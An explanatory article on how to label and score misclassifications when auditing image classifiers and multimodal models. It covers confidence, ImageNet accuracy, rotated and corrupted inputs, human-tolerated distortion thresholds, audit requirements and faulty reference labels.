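# Labelling and scoring misclassifications when auditing image models

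## Image classifiers, unusual inputs and what an audit asks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names an object in it, choosing the name from a fixed list called the label set. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn to link pixels to names from many photographs that people have already labelled. Developers then run the network on other labelled photographs and count how often its answer matches the reference label, which is the answer (or set of answers) that counts as right.

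Comparing a classifier's label with the correct one is easy for an ordinary photograph but harder when the picture is tilted, blurred or otherwise unusual. In a well-known case from *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), by Alcorn, Li and colleagues, a classifier labels an overturned school bus a "snowplow". Marcus and Davis reprint the picture in *Rebooting AI*, and Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, describes the bus as tipped over on its side on a snowy road. The label "snowplow" clearly differs from "school bus", but evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether to count it as an error, what kind of error it is, and how bad.

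### From pixels to a prediction

A classifier computes one raw score for every class in its label set. A function named softmax then turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If the raw score of class k is z_k and the label set has K classes, the share of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest share is called the prediction, and its share is called the confidence. "Prediction" is a technical term here and doesn't mean a forecast. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a guide to automated content analysis, suggests "guess" as a plainer word.

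Confidence measures how strongly a model scores one label relative to the others in its label set. In an invented example with three classes, a model gives a picture of the overturned bus raw scores of 4 for snowplow, 3 for school bus and 1 for minibus. Softmax converts these to shares of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (after rounding), so the model predicts snowplow with confidence 0.71. If snowplow is removed from the label set, the prediction becomes school bus with confidence 0.88, even though the picture and the two remaining raw scores are the same.

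So confidence compares the listed names with one another. It isn't, by itself, the probability that the answer is right. Because the shares always add up to 1, some class gets the largest share even when the picture shows nothing on the list. Confidence still gives some information about whether an answer is right. In the random object poses that Alcorn and colleagues generated, the typical confidence was 0.41 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, though they also found many wrong answers above 0.7.

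A multimodal model (a language model that also takes images as input), by contrast, answers in text. Shown the same picture, it might write "an overturned yellow bus in the snow", which is a good answer but isn't the name of any class. The evaluator has to map the text onto the label set before scoring it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods in use. The evaluator can let the model answer freely and look up the nearest class name, offer a few names as a multiple-choice question, or put the full list of class names in the prompt. Even with the full list, a model sometimes returns a name that isn't on it.

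Evaluators who want a multimodal model to behave like a classifier often give it strict instructions. The prompt in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) lists all 1,000 class names, demands exactly one of them, and adds, "If uncertain, guess the most likely class. Never apologise or mention uncertainty." This makes scoring simple, but it suppresses any sign of doubt, and a bare class name comes with no softmax share that could indicate doubt instead. The study made one request per picture, but one of its three models, Gemini-2.0-Flash, ran with a sampling setting that introduces randomness, so a second request with the same picture could have produced a different name.

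### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

The 1,000 names in that prompt come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Its builders sorted them under nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. In model testing, "ImageNet" usually means a smaller set made for a yearly competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents in detail. From 2012 on, this set had 1,000 classes and one label per image. It contained about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept private.

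How ImageNet's labels were made matters when scoring a model against them. Its builders searched the web for the name of a class, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. A label of "school bus" therefore means that several people agreed there was a school bus in the picture. The picture may also contain other objects, and one with both a bus and a traffic light (both ImageNet classes) still carries a single label.

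The organisers chose the label set's 1,000 classes so that none is a more general term for another, which means that "vehicle" can't be in the list alongside "school bus". A classifier therefore can't fall back on a general label such as "large vehicle" when the specific type is unclear. The list is very detailed for dogs, with 120 breeds.

The usual score on this set is top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the model's single best guess matches the one reference label. For N images with predictions ŷ_i and reference labels y_i,

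$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The main classifier in Alcorn and colleagues' study, Google's Inception-v3, has a top-1 accuracy of 77.45%. On 50,000 images that would mean 38,725 matches and 11,275 mismatches. The competition itself ranked entries by top-5 error, which forgives a model if the reference label is anywhere among its five highest-scoring classes. With the invented scores above, the overturned bus is wrong under top-1 and right under top-5, because school bus came second.

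### Kinds of unusual input

An input is "unusual" if it differs from the photographs a model has learned from. People mostly photograph buses, for example, upright, from a moderate distance and in decent light. Pictures can differ from this in several ways, and evaluators who combine them in one score will find it hard to interpret.

Rotating a whole picture of a bus turns the bus, the road and the sky together. The same parts of the bus stay visible, and a person can undo the change by tilting their head. In an unusual pose, the object has turned in three-dimensional space while the scene stays upright. Six numbers describe a pose, three for position and three for rotation, and most changes to them bring new surfaces into view, such as the roof or the underside. Alcorn and colleagues stress that rotating a flat picture cannot produce these views. A model that copes with tilted photographs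 may therefore still fail on overturned objects.

*RotBench* (2025) asked multimodal models to state whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The models recognised upright pictures as upright, and several, including GPT-4o, scored above 0.7 on upside-down ones, but all had trouble identifying 90 and 270 degrees. These scores don't measure how well the models classify rotated images, since a model could misjudge the rotation and still name the object correctly.

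A corruption degrades the image without moving the object or camera. Software adds noise, blur or frost at a chosen strength. This control makes corruptions convenient for testing but also risky, because an evaluator can raise the strength until nobody could tell what the picture shows.

An atypical example is a clean photograph of an object that is unusual for its class. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a stove that a model classified as a hamper. Rotation and corruption tests start from a normal photograph, so the evaluator can reuse its label for the altered version, but an unusual stove has no normal version to take a label from.

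The last kind is the out-of-vocabulary object, for which the label set has no class. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a picture of a chinchilla that the model labelled "hamster". The reference label was "syringe", because the picture also showed one. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, so no available label would have been right for the animal. An overturned school bus still has a correct label, "school bus".

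A real picture can be unusual in more than one way. Marcus points out that the bus is in both an unfamiliar orientation and an unfamiliar context. The pose or the snow may have produced the answer "snowplow", and an auditor can't tell which from one picture. To find out, the auditor would want pictures of an upright bus on a snowy road and an overturned bus on a dry one.

### How an audit differs from a benchmark

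An audit judges a system against a stated requirement. Published definitions differ in what else they require. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. *Audit Cards* (2025) is looser and includes any systematic, formal evaluation that an organisation carries out. It also distinguishes the audit from the evaluation that the auditor runs within it. That evaluation may well be a benchmark, so ImageNet can supply evidence for an audit without being an audit itself.

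A benchmark on its own is a way to compare models. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes how the ImageNet competition did this with fixed data, fixed metrics and a public leaderboard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the model with the best score is then generally considered the state of the art. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2015 winner, at 3.57%, was described as "super-human" because a trained person makes about 5% errors on the same task. That comparison holds for the photographs in the test, but an auditor can learn very little from it about overturned buses, because each class supplies 50 of the 50,000 validation images. A model could get every school bus wrong and lose only a tenth of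 a percentage point.

Faults in the test also do different damage. Suppose that 3% of the reference labels are wrong and that every model loses the same three points for it. The ranking stays as it was. But if the requirement is 95% accuracy, a model that is really right on 96% of the images scores about 93% and fails. (In practice wrong labels don't cost every model the same, as Kisel and colleagues found, so rankings suffer too.)

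An auditor of image models will usually have to write the requirement or press the client to write it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for the most advanced AI systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems integrated into larger ones, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and concluded that most of these audits look more like evaluations. A requirement such as "The model should be robust to unusual poses" is too vague, because no result could clearly violate it. A usable requirement specifies which pictures it covers, what counts as a right answer and how many errors are acceptable.

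### Four ways to record the overturned bus

An auditor might test an image model on 50 pictures of school buses in unusual positions and find that it labels 47 of them "school bus", two "minibus", and the overturned one "snowplow". The auditor could record that last label in four ways, and would be answering a different question each time.

| Entry for the snowplow answer | Question | Requirement | Result |
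|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | How often is the exact class right? | At least 95% | 47 of 50, or 94.0%: fail |
| Confusion between vehicles | How often does the answer name some vehicle? | At least 95% | 50 of 50: pass |
| Major error | Are there errors that a person would find obvious? | None | One: fail |
| Excluded image | How often is the exact class right, where a right answer exists? | At least 95% | 47 of 49, or 95.9%: pass |

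The ordinary error takes the least judgement to record. Alcorn and colleagues supply the argument for it, which is that a model should name an object's class when that class is known.

They also argue that the type of confusion matters, because a self-driving car needs to get at least some attributes of an unknown object right to limit the damage. The label "snowplow" gets several important attributes of the bus right, since a snowplow is also big, heavy and on the road. Other labels get far less right. Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, mentions vehicles that were labelled as a punching bag or a parachute. Still, a car that mistakes the bus for a working snowplow may expect it to drive on, and the label leaves out the passengers, who would matter a great deal to a rescue service.

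Vasudevan and colleagues define a major error as a prediction that a person who understands the class definitions would find obviously incorrect. The bus has no plough blade, so most reviewers would probably call this error major and treat the two minibuses in the table as minor. The rating is still a judgement call, and Vasudevan and colleagues concede that such ratings depend on the panel's worldview.

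There is a serious case for excluding the picture. Alcorn and colleagues insist on right answers, but they end by calling the classification of an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task", and from some angles a bus looks like just a yellow rectangle. To exclude this particular picture, an auditor would need evidence that people fail on it too, and a rule that applies to every picture, whatever the model answered. Suppose the rule removes all twelve overturned buses, eleven of which the model named correctly. That leaves 36 right answers out of 38, or 94.7%, and the model fails again. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends registering evaluation protocols in advance to protect against bias, and exclusion rules are an obvious thing to include.

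### The order of the decisions

An auditor faced with a wrong-looking answer has five things to settle:

1. Whether the image still has a right answer, after the tilt, the blur or the odd angle.
2. Whether the reference label is correct, and whether it leaves out other correct answers.
3. Which answers the model could have given, and how any free text became a class name.
4. What type of error remains, and how severe it is.
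5. How to add up the errors across images, angles and distortions, so that the total can stand against the requirement.

Following this order saves work and prevents some mistakes. Until somebody has checked the image and the label, a mismatch is only an apparent error, and grading its severity may be wasted effort. Vasudevan and colleagues had their panel check whether the model was wrong and whether the original label was correct before rating severity, which eliminated nearly half of the apparent errors. The error rate is calculated last because every earlier decision can change the number of errors or the number of images they are divided by.

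## Whether a tilted or distorted image still has a right answer

An auditor who tilts or blurs a photograph usually keeps its original reference label. The label remains valid only if it still describes what the altered picture shows and a person could still recognise the object. Otherwise the auditor has no grounds for counting a mismatch as the model's error.

Either condition can fail without the other. An upside-down 6 is legible, but it reads as a 9, so the label "6" is now false. A school bus behind heavy noise is still a school bus, so its label is true, but if nobody can make out the bus, marking "snowplow" as an error would be unfair. The auditor should relabel the digit and leave the bus out of the count.

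### Rotations that change the label

A simple rule can give the new label for printed characters. Under a 180-degree rotation, 6 and 9 swap, 0 and 8 stay the same, and 4 is no longer a digit. The order of digits in a longer number also reverses, so 68 becomes 89.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, used a rule of this kind to build a benchmark for multimodal models. It contains 342 strings of one to five characters, each as an original image and a rotated one. The researchers left out characters with no clear reading upside down. No rule covers pictures, so for 68 icons, drawings and other images whose meaning changes upside down, two annotators reviewed the answers for both views, and the researchers removed every image without a stable interpretation when rotated.

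Keeping the old labels for such images would badly distort a score. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, one of the nine open models in the study, read 96.2% of the rotated strings correctly. An evaluator who had kept the original labels would have counted those readings as errors wherever they differed from the labels. Asking a model of this kind to work out the new labels from the upright images would also be unreliable, since the best of the nine got only 6.14% of the strings right that way.

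The right label for a rotated image can depend on context. A 6 alone on a white card becomes a 9 when the card is rotated 180 degrees, but a 6 on the side of an overturned bus is still a 6, because the bus shows which way up the digit should be.

Rotation can also leave a picture without a definite answer to some questions. For *RotBench*, which tests whether models can tell how far a picture has turned, one annotator accepted, rejected or flagged each photograph. Three people then saw every flagged photograph in all four orientations, and the researchers dropped it if two or more of them answered wrongly. A simple tabletop photographed from above is unsuitable for this test because it looks much the same in every orientation. An auditor who tests object naming should still keep that photograph, because "what is this?" has a right answer whichever way the picture is turned.

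### How much distortion people tolerate

Noise and blur degrade an image without changing its label from one class to another, so the auditor has to decide how degraded an image can be before errors stop counting. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that people's answers should set this limit. If a change doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They call the range of such changes the human-tolerated range.

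To find that range they needed a scale for the amount of change. The strength setting in the software is a poor one, because the same brightness setting can rescue a dark photograph and ruin a bright one. Hu and colleagues instead measure the result, using an existing score called visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered version, and it equals 1 for a perfect copy. Their visual change is

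$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture} \\ 1 - \text{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so it runs from 0 (no harm done) to 1 (nothing left). Two altered versions of one car photograph came out at 0.507 and 0.985.

The experiment covered eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Five people judged each picture, giving 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals. The answers on originals serve as the baseline, because people make mistakes at this speed even on clean photographs.

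Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. They did this once for accuracy (whether the answer matched the reference label) and once for agreement (whether it matched the answer people gave for the original image).

| Change to the picture | Accuracy holds up to | Agreement holds up to |
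|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness the paper's running text gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead, so anyone who needs those two values should recompute them from the published answers.)

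In the contrast row, people's answers start to shift at 0.28, but their accuracy doesn't drop until 0.77. This can happen because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. Suppose people get 90 of 100 original pictures right. After a contrast change, they miss five of those 90 but get five right that they had missed before. Accuracy is still 90%, but ten answers have changed. For frost, accuracy drops before answers start to shift, which is possible because the two thresholds come from separate tests with separate baselines.

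The choice of threshold can decide whether a model passes an audit. In a hypothetical audit, a model that must reach 95% accuracy is tested on 1,000 frosted pictures spread evenly over the scale from 0 to 1. It gets 806 of the 840 pictures up to 0.84 right, but only half of the remaining 160. Its accuracy over all the pictures is 88.6%, so it fails. Within the human-tolerated range for accuracy, which ends at 0.84, it scores 96.0% and passes. If the auditor mistakenly uses the agreement threshold of 0.91, it scores 92.4% and fails.

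An auditor should be careful about reusing these numbers, because people in the experiment only had to tell cars from everything else. A frosted picture at 0.84 may clearly show a car without showing whether it's a minivan or a beach wagon, which are separate ImageNet classes. An audit of exact classes would need thresholds from people who chose between those classes. The thresholds also vary with the image collection. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have much lower resolution, the accuracy threshold for frost was 0.61. The results seem more stable within a single collection, since Hu and colleagues got matching curves when they repeated the analysis on random subsets of 60% of the images.

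The thresholds also describe averages. Some pictures below 0.84 may be impossible to recognise, and many above it may be easy, because people's accuracy only starts to fall at that point. Excluding every picture above 0.84 therefore favours the model.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, avoid the cut-off. They had 7,718 people sort pictures with 14 kinds of corruption into 16 everyday categories, again after 200 milliseconds, and drew a curve of human accuracy over the whole scale. With h(v) for people's accuracy at visual change v and m(v) for the model's, their index of human-relative robustness is

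$$1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; h(v) - m(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}$$

The index lowers a model's score only where people do better. Suppose people get 90% right in the lower half of the scale and 30% in the upper half, while a model gets 70% and 40%. People average 60%, and their 20-point lead over half the scale amounts to 10 points overall, so the index is 1 − 10/60, or 0.83. The model's lead on the worst pictures doesn't offset its deficit on the clearer ones. No network that Shen and colleagues tested fully matched people across the range.

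Both studies found that ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted ImageNet pictures with five fixed strengths per corruption, covers the range of distortion unevenly. According to Hu and colleagues, its brightness changes go beyond what people tolerate, while its noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of that limit. So a model may be penalised unfairly for errors on some over-bright pictures, and may pass the noise test without being tested on the hardest pictures that people can still recognise.

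### Two requirements, with and without labels

Hu and colleagues turn the human-tolerated range into two requirements. Correctness-preservation means that the model is at least as accurate on altered pictures within the range as on the originals:

$$\text{accuracy}(\Delta_v \le t_c) \;\ge\; \text{accuracy}(\text{originals})$$

Here t_c is the accuracy threshold from the table, such as 0.84 for frost. Checking this takes reference labels. Prediction-preservation needs none, because it compares the model's answers with one another:

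$$\text{agreement}(\Delta_v \le t_p) \;\ge\; \text{agreement}(\Delta_v \le \varepsilon)$$

Agreement is the share of altered pictures on which the model gives the same answer as on the original, t_p is the agreement threshold, and ε is small enough to include only the most lightly altered pictures. This check has the advantage that an auditor could run it on unlabelled footage from the client's own cameras.

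A model can pass a test of agreement while being wrong every time. If it labels a bus "snowplow" in the clean photograph and in every frosted version, its labels agree perfectly.

Correctness-preservation is also weaker than its name suggests. It too compares the model only with itself, so a model that is usually wrong can satisfy it. Hu and colleagues give an example in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labels three original pictures and six versions with altered brightness. ResNet50 is right on one of the three originals and two of the six altered versions, so its accuracy is 33% on both and it satisfies correctness-preservation. It fails prediction-preservation because it keeps its answer on all three of the mildest versions but on only five of the six overall. A client who wants a model that is usually right must also require a minimum accuracy on the originals.

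The two checks can also rank models differently. Among six ImageNet models tested on Gaussian noise, the one that came first on correctness-preservation came fifth on prediction-preservation.

### Why ResNet50 failed by half a percentage point

Passing either requirement is harder than the definitions make it look, because the auditor has only a sample of pictures. To check ResNet50 on Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 originals and added noise within the human-tolerated range. The model was right on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy versions, a mean gap of 0.0045. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.0061. Their rule for passing with 95% confidence is

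$$\text{mean gap} + 1.645 \times \text{standard deviation} \;\le\; 0$$

The factor 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in the upper tail. For ResNet50 the sum is 0.0045 + 0.0100 = 0.0145, which is above zero, so the model fails.

The model fails because the rule has the auditor assume that noise does harm until the data show otherwise. Many statistical tests start from the opposite assumption, that there's no drop, and look for evidence of one. With the same spread, such a test would find no significant drop, because 0.0045 is less than one standard deviation from zero. One auditor could therefore report "no significant loss of accuracy" and another "requirement not met" from the same figures.

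The rule may be too strict for a model that is already nearly perfect. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, ResNet50 would have to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which is impossible because its accuracy on clean ones is already above 99.5%. None of the 13 models in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, though several had gaps slightly below zero. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to training data that didn't cover the human-tolerated range, but the standard deviation probably contributed too. It measures variation between batches of only 50 pictures, so using larger batches would reduce it but running more of them wouldn't.

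Still, ResNet50's error rate nearly doubled, from 0.47% to 0.92%. Both rates are low because "car or not car" is an easy task. A sensible solution is to include a tolerated loss in the requirement. If the client accepts a loss of one percentage point, ResNet50 still fails, because 0.0145 is more than 0.01, but it passes if the client accepts two points.

### Objects in unusual poses

Visual change doesn't work as a scale for rotation. VIF is meant for local changes such as fading, blur or added noise, and it compares the two pictures place by place. When a bus turns over, most places in the frame show something different, so the score would probably indicate a huge loss even if every detail of the bus were still visible. For this reason, Shen and colleagues limit their method to pixel-level corruption and leave geometric changes to future research.

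For poses, then, an auditor needs direct evidence on whether people recognise the object, and the early studies didn't collect any. When Alcorn and colleagues placed 30 objects in random poses in 2018, the classifier labelled the median object correctly in 3.09% of its poses. That figure comes from an older classifier, and it reflects changes in position and distance as well as rotation. Some of the objects must have been tiny or partly outside the frame, and nobody checked how many of them a person could name.

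A smaller experiment in the same study is more convincing. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one angle at a time. The smallest turn that produced a wrong answer was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. A person who recognises a fire engine is unlikely to stop recognising it after a turn of 8 degrees, so those errors probably count as misclassifications.

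Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 17 objects. They kept each object near the centre at a sensible distance and varied only its rotation. Accuracy fell by 14.5% for the best network and 45.5% for the worst, and was lowest at 90 degrees. Training on rotated photographs helped when the whole picture turned but didn't fully protect networks against objects turning in depth.

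Abbas and Deny found that some of the best network's mistakes were ones a person would make too. It confused a hammerhead with another kind of shark in poses that hid the head, and they note that a jeep seen from below "could be any sort of car". The label "jeep" is still correct, but the picture no longer contains the evidence for it. The network also mistook a cannon for a harp, which a person wouldn't do. Abbas and Deny couldn't say how many errors were of each kind, and they called for a comparison with people to find out.

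In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas, Deny and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects against an empty background in 147 images, 51 upright and 96 rotated. People and models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score about 50%. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects, about the same as on upright ones. Five pure-vision networks (classifiers with no language component) averaged 99.6% on upright objects but 67.1% on rotated ones, and the best network scored 70.1% on the rotated objects.

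Among the multimodal models, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7% of the rotated objects right and GPT-4o 84.8%, while Claude 3 Opus, at 45.8%, did worse than guessing. Ollikka and colleagues caution that these objects may have been in Gemini's training data, because their 3D models were available online.

The human result shows that nearly all of these pictures still had a right answer, at least between the two names offered, but not that people could have picked the right class from a list of 1,000. Ollikka and colleagues avoided pairs that a non-specialist couldn't tell apart, such as golden retriever and labrador. A person who sees a jeep from below can easily choose "jeep" over "harp" without knowing whether it's a jeep or a minivan.

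### How long people get to look

Ollikka and colleagues also tested people under time pressure. Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, followed by a burst of visual noise. Participants correctly identified 90.2% of upright objects at 40 milliseconds and 98.0% at 150. Rotated objects were much harder, which lowered the human standard. The table applies the requirement "at least as accurate as people" to two of the models.

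| Viewing time | People, rotated objects | Best pure-vision network (70.1%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (97.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 69.8% | Pass | Pass |
| 150 milliseconds | 88.4% | Fail by 18.3 points | Pass |
| Unlimited | 98.9% | Fail by 28.8 points | Fail by 1.2 points |

Gemini's shortfall in the last row is about one picture, which is too small a difference to mean much. How the pure-vision network compares with people depends entirely on how long people see each picture. Even at 40 milliseconds, people and networks match only in their totals, because they mostly failed on different pictures.

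Unlimited viewing time seems the better standard for deciding whether an image still has a right answer, because the question is what the picture shows. People took two seconds on average when nobody hurried them, and someone who needs that long to recognise an upside-down stretcher has still recognised it. A time limit makes more sense if the audit is meant to test whether a system can replace a person who has to react at a glance. Hu and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison between people and machines fair.

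The thresholds of Hu and colleagues may be too lenient on models, because people given more time might have coped with more frost or noise, which would have widened the human-tolerated range. How much wider is unknown, since Ollikka and colleagues varied viewing time for poses but not for corruptions.

The unlimited-time test also differed from the 150-millisecond test in ways other than viewing time. People saw the two names alongside the picture, no noise followed it, and they had already seen the same pictures in the timed test. Ollikka and colleagues expected the earlier glimpse to make little difference because the untimed task was so easy. The names may have mattered more, since people could check each one against the picture while looking at it. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds doesn't have this problem.

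### Test images chosen because one network failed

Ollikka and colleagues chose the pictures based on whether a network called EfficientNet labelled them correctly, so the sample was not neutral. They took 180 random rotations of each object and picked one that the network got right and, where possible, one that it got wrong. It got every rotation right for six objects, which left 51 rotated pictures it had recognised and 45 it hadn't.

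Networks tend to share mistakes, so this selection lowered the other networks' scores too. The five pure-vision networks averaged 80.0% on the pictures that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2%, barely better than guessing, on those it had got wrong. People did about equally well on both. The conclusion that people are better still holds, because even on the pictures EfficientNet had got right, the best of the five networks reached only 82%, while people were close to 100%.

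The size of the difference is less certain. The overall figure of 67.1% weights the two groups of pictures equally, but EfficientNet failed on only about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the groups by how often they occur gives 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2, or roughly 76%. This is a rough estimate because it assumes the chosen pictures are typical of their groups. If the requirement were 75% on randomly posed objects, the same answers would fail with equal weighting but pass with weighting by frequency.

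Some bias would remain even then, because the wrong name on offer was always one of EfficientNet's guesses, and other networks were likely to choose it more often than people did. An auditor can avoid most of this bias by drawing the poses at random and having people screen them, without using any model in the selection.

### Newer multimodal models

The models in that comparison date from 2024, and later rotation tests of newer models have mostly used different questions. *RotBench*, which doesn't test object naming, found that all its models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had trouble with 90 and 270 degrees, while people averaged above 97% in every orientation. Training one model further on rotated pictures didn't solve the problem, because any gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270.

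The picture half of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is closer to a naming task. All nine open models scored 12 to 19 percentage points lower on the upside-down views than on the originals. But those images were chosen because they have a different meaning upside down, and the second meaning may be harder to see. An auditor therefore can't assume that rotating ordinary photographs would lower scores by the same amount.

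Neither benchmark rotates objects in depth, as was done with the school bus. Gemini scored near human level in 2024, but its training data may have overlapped with the test pictures, so there is good reason not to assume that a current multimodal model will either fail or pass on such pictures. To test a particular model, the auditor would do best to make new pictures from objects that aren't available online. People should then name each object without a time limit, using the same list of names as the model. If most of them can't name the object, the picture has no right answer in that test, regardless of the model's output.

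## Wrong and incomplete reference labels

A picture can have a clear right answer and still carry the wrong reference label. ImageNet's validation set contains a photograph of a suspension bridge that the original labellers called a "pier". If an auditor tilts the photograph by ten degrees, people will still see a bridge, and a model's correct answer of "suspension bridge" will still be counted as an error.

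Wrong and incomplete reference labels are common. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. The best classifiers' predictions differ from the original labels on roughly 10% of the images, so an auditor can't assume that a mismatch is a model error.

### Wrong, incomplete and overlapping labels

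The pier example is a plain mistake, but other wrong labels take research to find. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different species that looks almost identical to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

A label can also be true but incomplete. One picture labelled "computer mouse" shows objects from eight ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction of "desk" as an error, even though the picture shows a desk. The official label is usually the search term that found the picture, and it may not name the most prominent object. Volkov and colleagues found more than one class in 33.3% of the images.

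Finally, two classes can overlap, so that one object has two correct labels. ImageNet has the classes "African elephant" and "tusker", and an African elephant with tusks belongs to both. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes for the same thing, and a woollen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool". The organisers made sure that no class sits above another in WordNet's hierarchy, but some classes still overlap in meaning. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) lists overlapping and ambiguous class definitions among the dataset's main problems, alongside incorrect labels and duplicate images.

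Sometimes the name of a class doesn't fit its pictures. For example, almost every picture in the class "black-footed ferret" shows a domestic ferret. One can count all those labels as wrong, or rename the class "domestic ferret" and count them as right. The relabellers renamed the class, and Volkov and colleagues generally preferred renaming classes to discarding pictures. Their figure of 12% would presumably have been higher without such renaming.

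Labels are wrong more often than average for classes that only a specialist can tell apart. Kisel and colleagues tested models on 159 expert-relabelled pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets. The original labels were right for only 70.4% of the pictures. GPT-4o scored 64.2% against the original labels and 84.3% against the expert's.

### Admissible labels and multi-label accuracy

The usual remedy, which Volkov and colleagues also adopt, is to score each image against a set of correct answers. Let L_i be the set of classes that annotators found in image i. For any class a, let E(a) be the set that contains a and every class with the same meaning, so that E(laptop) consists of "laptop" and "notebook computer". Joining these sets for all the classes in L_i gives the admissible labels A_i:

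$$A_i = \bigcup_{a \in L_i} E(a)$$

Multi-label accuracy is the share of images on which the model's prediction ŷ_i is one of the admissible labels. If V is the set of images that contain at least one class from the label set,

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \in A_i]$$

If annotators found a laptop and a desk in a picture, any of the labels "laptop", "notebook computer" or "desk" counts as correct.

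This works for interchangeable names. "African elephant" and "tusker" are not equivalent, because a tusked boar is a tusker but not an elephant. When classes overlap like this, the annotators working with Volkov enter only the more specific one, and the more general one is added automatically.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, applied this kind of scoring to the full validation set, and their version is known as ReaL accuracy. They found that recent classifiers had improved much less on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the progress on the original labels may therefore have come from models learning the labellers' habits.

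The number of admissible labels for an image depends partly on judgement. ReaL gives more than one label to 14.9% of the images, less than half the share found by Volkov and colleagues. Their annotators first labelled every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from the surroundings. This made the labels depend on how hard each annotator looked, so Volkov and colleagues changed the instruction to labelling objects that stand out on first viewing.

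Accepting more labels per picture makes the test easier. On pictures with several classes, the classifier EVA-02 is right 91.1% of the time if any admissible label counts, but only 58.8% if the answer must name the largest object.

This can make multi-label accuracy too lenient for an audit of one particular object. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 50 pictures of overturned school buses, ten of which also show a traffic light. The model labels 42 of the pictures "school bus" and six of those ten "traffic light", and gives the other two a wrong label. Its multi-label accuracy is 96%, which meets a 95% requirement, but it identified the bus in only 84% of the pictures.

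The six "traffic light" predictions don't prove that the model failed to recognize the bus, since a classifier that gives one label can name only one object. The auditor could test this by cropping each picture to show only the bus. Volkov and colleagues did this for 38,628 objects, and EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on full images to 77.8% on the crops. Some of that drop probably comes from the missing surroundings, because supervised classifiers like EVA-02 learn from full images.

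### The danger of reviewing only the errors

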